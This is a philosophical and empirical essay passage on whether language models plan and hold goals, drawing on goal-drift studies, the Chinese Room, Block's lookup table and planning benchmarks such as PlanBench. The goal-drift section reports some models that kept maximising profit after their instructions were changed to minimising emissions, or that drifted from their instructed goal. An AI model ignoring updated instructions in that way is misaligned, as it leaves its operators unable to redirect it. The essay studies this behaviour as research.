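### A goal in the prompt

Suppose an engineer removes the pole's position from the pole-seeker's memory and prints it on a card in front of the robot's camera. If the robot reads the card and drives exactly as before, someone who thought it was planning has little reason to say that it has stopped. On this view, whether a system is planning doesn't depend on whether its goal is stored inside it or given in a prompt.

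The usual reply is that anyone can delete a goal that exists only in the prompt. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, an essay on language models and inner speech, Buckner stresses how easily this happens with models trained only to predict text. Such a model can answer an insult with a vicious retort, but if someone deletes the insult from the prompt, no grudge remains. Buckner concludes that these models lack consistent long-term goals.

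That argument is about standing aims. It doesn't show that the model has no representation of the goal while using it, since a prompt can affect the output only by changing the numbers inside the network. Planning doesn't seem to need a standing aim to reach the particular goal either. A travel agent can plan a customer's holiday in a place the agent has no wish to see, and forget the destination afterwards.

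### Swapping the goal and blocking the route

Four tests help show what kind of goal a system has: swapping its goal for another, giving it a goal that was absent from its training, blocking its usual route, and making its first attempt fail to see whether it notices and tries again. A system that merely repeats a familiar sequence should fail all four. A system that uses a goal from its prompt should behave differently when the prompt changes, but one with a strong standing aim might not. The experiments below used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

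*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B could find its way through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. Swapping the starting square and the goal didn't significantly change the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on a habit of going in a particular direction.

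They also put a locked door across the only route, so the model had to fetch a key before going to the goal. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

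Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the useless key, like the red objects in the maze, separates what usually goes with success from what the prompt asks for. The result is also consistent with conditional sampling, in which a strong prior can outweigh part of the evidence about the goal. However, the experiment doesn't test a truly new goal, because reaching a marked square is a very common task.

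Swapping the goal partway through a task is more demanding. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models run a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. They then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions, left the record of earlier trades in place, and continued for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

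The models may have failed to switch because they were continuing the pattern of their earlier trades, rather than because they had a standing aim. Another experiment makes this more plausible. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted away from its instructions to maximise profit. Other models then took over with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, but they now generally drifted further from it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A model with a firm aim of its own shouldn't pick up another model's lapses so easily.

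In a longer version, several models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they already held. In Bratman's terms, they had taken up the goal but hadn't revised the rest of their plans to fit it. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, also found that models drifted more through inaction than through wrong decisions.

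### Giving up too early

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the ratio

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random actions}}.$$

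In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17 but averages only 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75. The researchers estimate a model's abilities by testing each part of the task separately.

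Each measurement of a block's height contained random error, so a good estimate required several. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough for it to use its full ability.

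Everitt and colleagues tested persistence directly by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down when it reached a certain height. The models could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. In a different task, one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all the ability they had shown in the separate tests.

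These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues note, developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurement. A low score could therefore come from a goal learned in training that competes with the one in the prompt.

It is also impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a wrong move comes from a weak goal or a wrong picture of the situation. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. An average of 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Many errors may therefore have come from pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid.

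The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker. The researchers patched in activations from a grid with the agent or goal moved. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it produced its answer. Replacing everything the network computes while processing the grid is close to giving it a different prompt.

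### Learning about goals by predicting agents

A model trained only to predict text never receives a reward for reaching the pole or building a tower. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that it can still learn to represent goals. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model can predict the next word better if it infers the author's beliefs and goals. Andreas claims that language models sometimes do infer them, and that the resulting representations influence the text the models produce.

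A small experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions between them. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles, with no information about who wrote them. A probe could identify the kind of author from the model's activations at the fifth token 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the model's starting activations to the average for authors of the first kind, 89 per cent of the articles it generated were consistent with those authors' beliefs.

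As evidence about goals in real models, Andreas cites an experiment in which Lin and colleagues asked a language model questions whose answers online are often false. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 per cent. The experiment shows that describing an author's aims changes the output, but it doesn't show how the model represents those aims.

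The argument doesn't prove that a good predictor must represent goals. To predict the pole-seeker on open ice, a model only needs to learn to answer "a mile north". It needs something like the pole's position only if the recordings include inlets, detours and changes of destination. Even then, it might rely on many local rules instead, though these would become harder to learn as situations became more varied.

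In an online discussion of systems like the Decision Transformer, one participant accepted that predicting a goal-directed agent well requires simulating one, and concluded that a pure predictor is itself somewhat goal-directed. Sceptics reply that a model can represent other agents' goals without having any. A detective may work out which house a burglar will rob next without wanting to rob it. Buckner calls language models "agent smoothies", blended from millions of documents by people with different perspectives. Andreas agrees that the encyclopedia model as a whole is not an agent with its own intentions, because its beliefs are not coherent from one article to the next.

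But the detective only predicts the burglary, whereas if a program carries out a model's predictions of the pole-seeker's moves, a real robot goes round the inlet. The model's representation of the pole helps to steer that robot, and during the journey that representation does what the stored position did in the original robot. The goal may have come from someone else, but so does a navigation system's goal.

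The objection is stronger when the imitated agents sometimes give up. Suppose a third of the explorers in the recordings turned back at the inlet. A perfect predictor would also turn back a third of the time, whereas the pole-seeker would continue as long as there was a way round. Conditioning the predictor on arrival would remove the retreats, but might also favour routes that succeeded by luck.

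The participant in the online discussion thought that a model becomes more goal-directed, and its output less varied, when training repeatedly reinforces its own successful samples. This would make retreats rarer even if no one asked for arrival. Buckner, too, criticizes models trained on prediction alone. Developers had given the chatbots in the trading and tower experiments further training, so the chatbots' persistence can't show how goal-directed a model becomes from prediction alone.

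## The Chinese Room and whether the parts or the whole can plan

When a robot gets around the inlet by following a language model's predictions, it is hard to say what planned the route. The model never moves, the robot only turns its wheels, and the program between them only passes messages. Since 1980, philosophers have argued about a similar case, in which a man writes perfect Chinese without knowing the language.

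### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say, and the program could answer such questions too. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that the program literally understood the stories and that it explained how people understand them.

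Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good.

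The argument has four premises:

1. By following the rules, the man does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. He doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. The details of the program make no difference, because a person could follow any program in this way.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He says the program lacks intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. In his view, brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, and other materials might have those powers too.

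### Parts, wholes and a cleaner

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle answers the systems reply by saying that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that the reply proves too much. One can describe a stomach as processing information, so if the right inputs, outputs and program are enough for understanding, stomachs may understand things too.

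The philosopher Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, objects to the form of the argument, which moves from a premise about the man to a conclusion about the system. In the same way, one could argue that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. This is the error of composition, inferring that a whole lacks some ability because its parts lack it. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a similar point from Paul and Patricia Churchland, that no neuron understands English although the whole brain does.

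The memorising answer runs in the other direction, from the man to a system inside him. Copeland points out that it depends on the principle that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. In his counterexample, researchers imprint a theorem-proving program on a small area of a man's brain and connect it to a keyboard and screen. The man doesn't understand the results, so part of him can prove theorems that he can't. Inferring that a part has or lacks an ability because the whole does is the fallacy of division.

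Such inferences sometimes hold. If no part of a machine contains copper, the machine contains none, and if the machine weighs less than a kilogram, so does every part. But they fail for abilities that depend on how the parts work together. Searle finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could jointly understand what the man alone doesn't, but this judgement about the case doesn't follow from the premises. Copeland claims only that the argument is unsound, not that the room understands.

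The virtual-mind reply goes further than the systems reply by holding that running the program may create a mind that is neither the man nor the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Cole's argument for this, in which the same program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs, the Korean answers express another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds here, there are two, and neither can be identical with the man who does the work for both. John McCarthy, quoted in Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, similarly argued that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another that the first is carrying out.

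This reply also answers the memorising argument, since the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out a second mind, run in his head, that understands it. The reply doesn't show that such a mind exists. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such an understanding could exist without affecting the man's own consciousness.

### A room that makes plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the Chinese Room partly to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions that a person could follow without knowing how to play or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. The example of the robot at the locked door allows a simpler version of the thought experiment.

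Suppose a clerk receives two cards, one showing a circle and the other a star. His rulebook has a chart of what the letters A, B and C do to each shape. A turns a circle into a triangle, B turns a triangle into a square, and C turns a square into a star. All other combinations leave the shape unchanged. The clerk looks up what each letter does to the circle and writes down any new shape with the letters that produced it. He then does the same with each new shape until the star appears. After at most nine lookups, he writes "A, B, C" and pushes the paper through a slot. The people outside know that the circle means a robot without a key, the star means a robot on the far side of the door, and the letters mean fetch, open and walk.

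This is a search, and it adapts to new problems. If the first card shows a triangle, meaning the robot already has the key, the answer is "B, C". If the lock breaks and someone changes the chart to show that B now turns a circle into a square, the room's answer no longer includes fetching the key.

The clerk does all the work, but his aim is to follow the rules. He would work just as carefully if the star meant that the robot had fallen down a shaft. The rulebook contains the method but does nothing unless someone follows it. Its author deserves credit for the general method but didn't work out this plan, and may have died before anyone asked about this door.

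So if anything here plans, it is the whole room or a virtual planner that the clerk's work creates. Suppose a second client pays for plans to keep the robot out. By Cole's reasoning, the room now contains two planners with opposite goals. But planning doesn't require a standing aim, so a simpler description is that the room plans for two clients, as a travel agent does.

If the clerk memorises the rulebook, he can answer "A, B, C" without the room. If someone asks him in English how a robot should get through a locked door, he will also say to fetch the key, open the door and walk through. He wouldn't notice that he had given the same answer twice. Only the English answer comes from planning that he would recognise as his own, but that doesn't show that the other answer involved no planning.

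### A book of finished plans

The most influential argument that the process matters is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

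Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it responds sensibly to anything anyone types. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses, not just on its capacity to respond sensibly.

The equivalent for planning is a rulebook that lists a finished plan for each pair of cards and contains no chart. The clerk looks up the circle and the star and copies out "A, B, C". This room gives the same answers as the searching room. Nothing in it works out which actions lead where, though whoever compiled the book may have done so.

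One objection to such tables is their size. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't affect his argument, because defining intelligence as a capacity is a claim about the concept, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to refute it.

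Size matters more when we ask how an actual system works. For the building with 30 doors, a book of plans would need about a billion billion entries, one for each combination of start and goal, but the searching clerk's chart could describe each door in a few lines. If a device gives good plans for many more combinations than it has room to store, it isn't just looking them up.

In an online discussion of the Chinese Room, one participant used this argument to deny that GPT models are lookup tables. Another answered that a table can be compressed. That is true, but if retrieving an entry from the compressed table involves working out which actions lead to the goal, the room is planning again.

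Size still can't define intelligence. Daniel Dennett suggested adding the condition that the system avert an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that if this means postponing the explosion, a large enough table might qualify, but if it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not, since human thinking may also succeed only by postponing it. The same problem arises for planning, where no known method is fast on every problem.

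The table's origin matters in a different way, because it determines whose intelligence the machine shows. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. If engineers instead build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child rather than the parents.

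The table machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because its answers came from someone else. Block adds in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if its tapes were the product of a cosmic accident. If a book of plans were produced by accident, the robot would still get through the door even though nobody had planned anything, so a working plan doesn't prove that anyone or anything planned it.

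It is harder to say whether a trained network plans. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from earlier searches, but in a new position nobody has already worked out the move, whereas the programmers had already thought of the pun. The network has to generalize from the positions it trained on, and that may or may not be planning.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. A book of plans has a weakness that shows in behaviour. If the lock breaks, the searching clerk needs only one new line in the chart, while the book needs a new entry for every plan that involves the door. A defender of Block can answer that the compilers could have included plans for every possible state of the lock. The rooms would then behave the same again, but the book would be even larger.

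### Giving the clerk a die

Block's machine samples from a conditional distribution when it chooses at random among the matching conversations. A planning version would be a book that lists several working plans for each start and goal, with instructions for the clerk to choose one by rolling a die. The book's distribution over plans could be exactly right for every start and goal, so anyone who accepts Block's verdict on the lookup table must reject claim (c) as it stands. A defender of (c) can deny the verdict or add a condition on how the system produces its samples.

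Suppose the robot has four steps, so that nine of the 81 possible sequences work. Three different rulebooks could give each of the nine the same probability:

- **List:** The clerk rolls a die to choose among the nine plans in the book.
- **Trial and error:** The clerk rolls the die four times to get a random sequence of letters, follows it through the chart, and starts again unless it ends at the star. This takes nine tries on average.
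- **Arithmetic:** The book contains the billions of numbers that make up a trained network. The clerk multiplies and adds as instructed to get a probability for each letter, rolls the die to choose one, and repeats the calculation for the next.

The list involves no more planning than Block's table, while trial and error is a crude search. The arithmetic could be lookup, search or something in between. With eight billion parameters and one multiplication per second, the clerk would need about 250 years per letter and would learn nothing about doors. The room looks ahead, as the Sokoban networks do, if changing the figures on the clerk's scratch paper that seem to represent a later action also changes the first letter. The clerk uses the die in the same way in all three rooms, so the rooms differ in the rest of the procedure.

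### Whether a plan must be about something

Whether a system can plan may be a separate question from whether it understands. Searle says that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", so even he accepts that a system can have some abilities without understanding anything. If planning is like calculating in this respect, the searching room plans, whether or not it understands anything.

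Searle warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a plan from the room gets a real robot through a real door. In this respect a plan is like a calculation, which still gives a correct answer when it is simulated.

The opposing view is that a plan must be about something for the planner, so a string of letters that means nothing to anyone in the room is not a plan. The same chart could describe a journey, with the circle as home, the star as work, and the letters as taking a tram, a train and a bus. The clerk would do the same things, so nothing he does makes "A, B, C" a plan for the door rather than the journey. Searle holds that any intentionality computers seem to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use them.

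In another essay, Block observes that the same motions could be throwing or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. Someone could similarly say that "fetch, open, walk" is a plan only if it comes from a state of mind directed at the door, and that otherwise it could just as well be a line from a song.

One answer is to connect the room to the robot. Suppose the circle card appears only when the robot's camera shows that it has no key, and the letter A makes its gripper pick one up. The tram journey is then a worse interpretation, because the cards and letters have no connection with trams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a similar answer in 1980. He held that symbols can have content if they have the right causal connections with the world, and that a man shuffling symbols might be the wrong kind of connection.

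Searle considers a robot of this kind and isn't persuaded. He argues that the camera only gives the man more symbols, and that the man "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". This objection matters if a plan in the full sense includes an intention, as Bratman thought, because the clerk has no intention about the door. But his lack of an intention doesn't show that the robot as a whole lacks one. That inference would repeat the error of composition, unless a separate argument shows that intentions require more than the right organisation and connections.

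Searle argues that if the phrase "information processing" implies intentionality, programmed computers don't do it, and if the phrase doesn't, stomachs and rainstorms do it too. The same dilemma would apply to planning, but planning can escape it because its functional definition is much more demanding. The searching room accepts a description of a goal and produces a different sequence of actions when someone changes the goal. A stomach doesn't, so one can say that the room plans without saying that everything does.

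Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "planning" means. People commonly say that a navigation system has planned a route. Searle would call this a metaphor, because we extend our own purposes to our tools. We need the functional concept to ask whether the robot will cope with a broken lock, and Searle's to ask whether anything in the room knows what it is doing. The functional concept is enough to assess claim (c), unless defenders of the claim also say that the system understands its plans.

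### The same errors about language models

People argue that language models can't plan as a whole because each pass through the network yields only probabilities for the next token. This is the fallacy of composition, and it makes the "improv artist" description sound more convincing than it is.

Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, calls this a nice statement of what the models do "at bottom", but points out that at bottom human brains only fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this yields meaning. So describing the small steps doesn't settle what the whole can do. The comparison with brains doesn't show that language models understand or plan, and Rapaport doubts that they understand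 language.

A participant in the online discussion of the Chinese Room took the comparison further, arguing that every person is a Chinese Room because people consist of particles that follow simple rules. The participant concluded that if people can be conscious, so can a large enough program. The point about particles is a good answer to anyone who argues that a whole must be mindless because its parts are. But the conclusion about programs also requires that brains produce consciousness by carrying out a computation, which Searle denies.

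Another participant committed the error of division by arguing that, because the room answers every question correctly, Searle was wrong to say that the man doesn't understand Chinese. At most, the correct answers show that the room understands it. Someone else in the discussion had rightly asked who or what is supposed to know Chinese. According to the essay that started the discussion, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole room could if it used a model of how things in the world are related instead of a lookup table.

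Imprecise names make it easier to commit the fallacy of division, which is to assume that a part has the properties of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schank credits a computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper, but credits the program in the text. Rapaport reports that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan distinguishes a language model, which is a mathematical model of how tokens are distributed in text, from the larger system that contains it, such as ChatGPT. Rapaport calls the distinction important but says he will usually ignore it and call both "LLMs". That may do little harm to his argument, which is mainly about how people respond to a system's output.

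Confusing the parts with the whole does more harm in a dispute about planning. A product may combine a language model with a scaffold that stores partial plans, a search procedure that compares them and a verifier that rejects the ones that fail. The product may find a working plan even if the model can't find one alone, so its success doesn't show that the model did the planning. Finding out what each component contributes takes experiments that remove or replace one at a time.

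## Language models, verifiers and who produced the plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case against crediting language models with the plans they output. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he argues that the models produce candidate plans by "approximate retrieval", recalling and blending plans like those in their training text. On this view, the credit for a correct plan goes to whatever checks the candidates, which may be a verifier program or a person who steers the model without realising it.

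### The horse that could count

Kambhampati compares the person to the people who questioned Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood where Hans couldn't see them. Questioners who had done the arithmetic moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped.

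Someone who asks a chatbot for a plan can make the same mistake. They notice a flaw in one step, ask the model to reconsider it, and repeat this until the plan looks right, using their own knowledge of good plans to decide when to stop. Kambhampati says that the credit and blame then belong "squarely to the human in the loop". He adds that this way of prompting is of little use to people who can't check the answer themselves.

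The comparison is limited because a horse that keeps tapping passes through every number in turn, so a signal to stop is enough to get any answer from it. A model doesn't go through every plan, so a person can stop it at the right one only if it writes that plan. The model has to supply the steps if the person only says yes or no, but it may contribute very little if the person's hints contain them.

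### The LLM-Modulo loop

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness. One is VAL, a program that follows the plan action by action and checks that each action is possible and that the plan ends at the goal. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan.

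If the model proposed *open, fetch, walk* for the robot at the locked door, VAL would report that opening requires the key. The feedback can also be a bare "try again", a list of every error, or a suggested piece of a plan. People help write the world description that the critics use, but they stay out of the loop, which prevents the Clever Hans effect.

The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that fails according to its description of the world. So the loop never returns such a plan, however bad the language model is. But it returns a plan only if the model writes one that the verifier accepts.

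Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners need far less computation for problems they can handle. The loop is meant for problems that nobody has fully written down in a planner's language. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time with the best prompting methods. Adding critics raised its success rate about sixfold within ten rounds.

### GPT-4 with and without a checker

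The case rested on tests like those Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues reported in 2023 in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4, then the best model, produced correct plans for an average of about 12 per cent of problems across the test domains. It solved about 34 per cent of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and at most 14 per cent of problems about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised Blocksworld by renaming the actions and objects, GPT-4 solved at most 4.3 per cent without examples of worked reasoning in the prompt. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so the researchers took the drop as a sign that GPT-4 was retrieving plans.

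They also ran an early test of how much the language model contributes to the final plan. LPG, a classical planner, starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. The researchers gave it GPT-4's plans, random plans or an empty plan, and it needed far fewer search steps when it started from GPT-4's. The wrong plans therefore contained useful information. But LPG can also plan from nothing, so GPT-4's plans shortened the search without being necessary for it.

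Up to 15 rounds of feedback from the verifier VAL raised the success rate to 82 per cent in Blocksworld and 70 per cent in package delivery, but only to about 10 per cent in the disguised version of Blocksworld.

Many researchers believed that a model could get similar gains by criticising its own answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 by examining the parts of the loop separately. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds: Blocksworld, its disguised version, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), and colouring a graph so that no two connected points match. In the repetition conditions, the program sent the same prompt repeatedly until a sound verifier accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

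| Task | One try | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier names the first error, 15 rounds | Same prompt, up to 15 tries | Same prompt, up to 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-criticism lowered the score on three of the four tasks. When tested separately as a checker, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so a loop that relied on it would discard right answers and continue to wrong ones. The large gains came from the sound verifier, and simply repeating the prompt preserved most of them. The claim that the content of feedback hardly matters does not hold for Blocksworld, where naming the error solved 19 more problems than repetition did with the same number of tries.

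Repeated sampling rules out the Clever Hans effect because the verifier gives the model no feedback. GPT-4 produced every step of an accepted plan, and the verifier only determined when sampling stopped.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, on PlanBench. Kambhampati's group had built this benchmark from problems like those the group gave GPT-4.

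o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, or 37.3 per cent when random strings replaced the names. But its success rate fell to 23.6 per cent on 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks. It recognised 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the standard problems in about an eighth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

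Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since revised to cover newer models). They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked their answers afterwards. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

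| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models can't produce working plans on their own is therefore false for these models. VAL checked their output only after they had finished, so its results couldn't affect the plans.

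The argument from disguised names is also much weaker now, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were scrambled. The model's intermediate text shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, and memory may have helped it there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it did with the original names. It also wrote much more intermediate text when the names were scrambled, which is consistent with a process that does more work on harder problems. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) had denied that models like DeepSeek's R1 work this way.

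Other parts of Kambhampati's position still hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, and without a verifier a user can't be sure which of its plans to trust. Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, and that classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan.

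*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used PlanBench to compare models alone with a system in which the model translates the problem into a formal language and a classical planner solves it. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored between 97 and 99 per cent on four kinds of problem, and adding the planner made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 scored between 7 and 49 per cent alone and between 90 and 100 with the planner. Its low scores are hard to reconcile with the older GPT-5's results on harder problems, so they may reflect how the model was run. The answers were also graded by GPT-5-mini, which is less reliable than a program like VAL.

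Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam respond to results like these by saying that training has "compiled" the verifier's signal into the model. In this form of amortised planning, a verifier picks out the model's correct answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. The resulting model is a better generator, but the checking that improved it happened during training.

This reply is convincing as an account of training, but it shifts the question from what the model can do to where the ability came from. If it showed that a reasoning model doesn't plan, it would also show that people who learned to plan by having a teacher mark their work don't plan. Kambhampati and his co-authors also concede that the training works only if the original model sometimes gets the answer right, because otherwise the verifier has no correct answers to select.

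### Two kinds of planning ability

A single success rate can hide a weakness in one part of planning. In a July 2026 report, Huang and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. They found that two abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The first, operational reasoning, covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, covers the whole space of possibilities, such as which situations are reachable and which ones every plan must pass through. For example, the robot without a key must hold the key at some point in every successful plan.

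In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of success on each ability:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much the question demands of each, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.09, and perfecting the first ability raises it only to 0.10. The product fitted the answers better than a sum in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other.

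Operational reasoning improved with larger models and more reasoning before the answer, but structural enumeration barely changed. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93 per cent on checking plans and 7 per cent on identifying actions that can never become possible. Its plan-checking score suggests that GPT-4's failure to check its own work was a limit of that model, though the two tests differ.

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of reachable situations in the prompt. This raised its score on questions about which situations are reachable from 57 to 70 per cent. When the model instead had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35 per cent. Across all the questions, its program usually failed to produce a correct list, but the model answered correctly all 325 times the program succeeded.

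These results seem to conflict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Huang and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models. A model can also solve many planning problems without surveying the possibilities. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often relied on the rule of putting every block on the table first.

### Plans that agents write and don't follow

The scaffold around a model may also deserve credit for the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) tested three open models on household tasks in a text simulation, two sets of website tasks, and software bugs. Each model wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary loop with the plan in its context, choosing one action at a time and observing the result.

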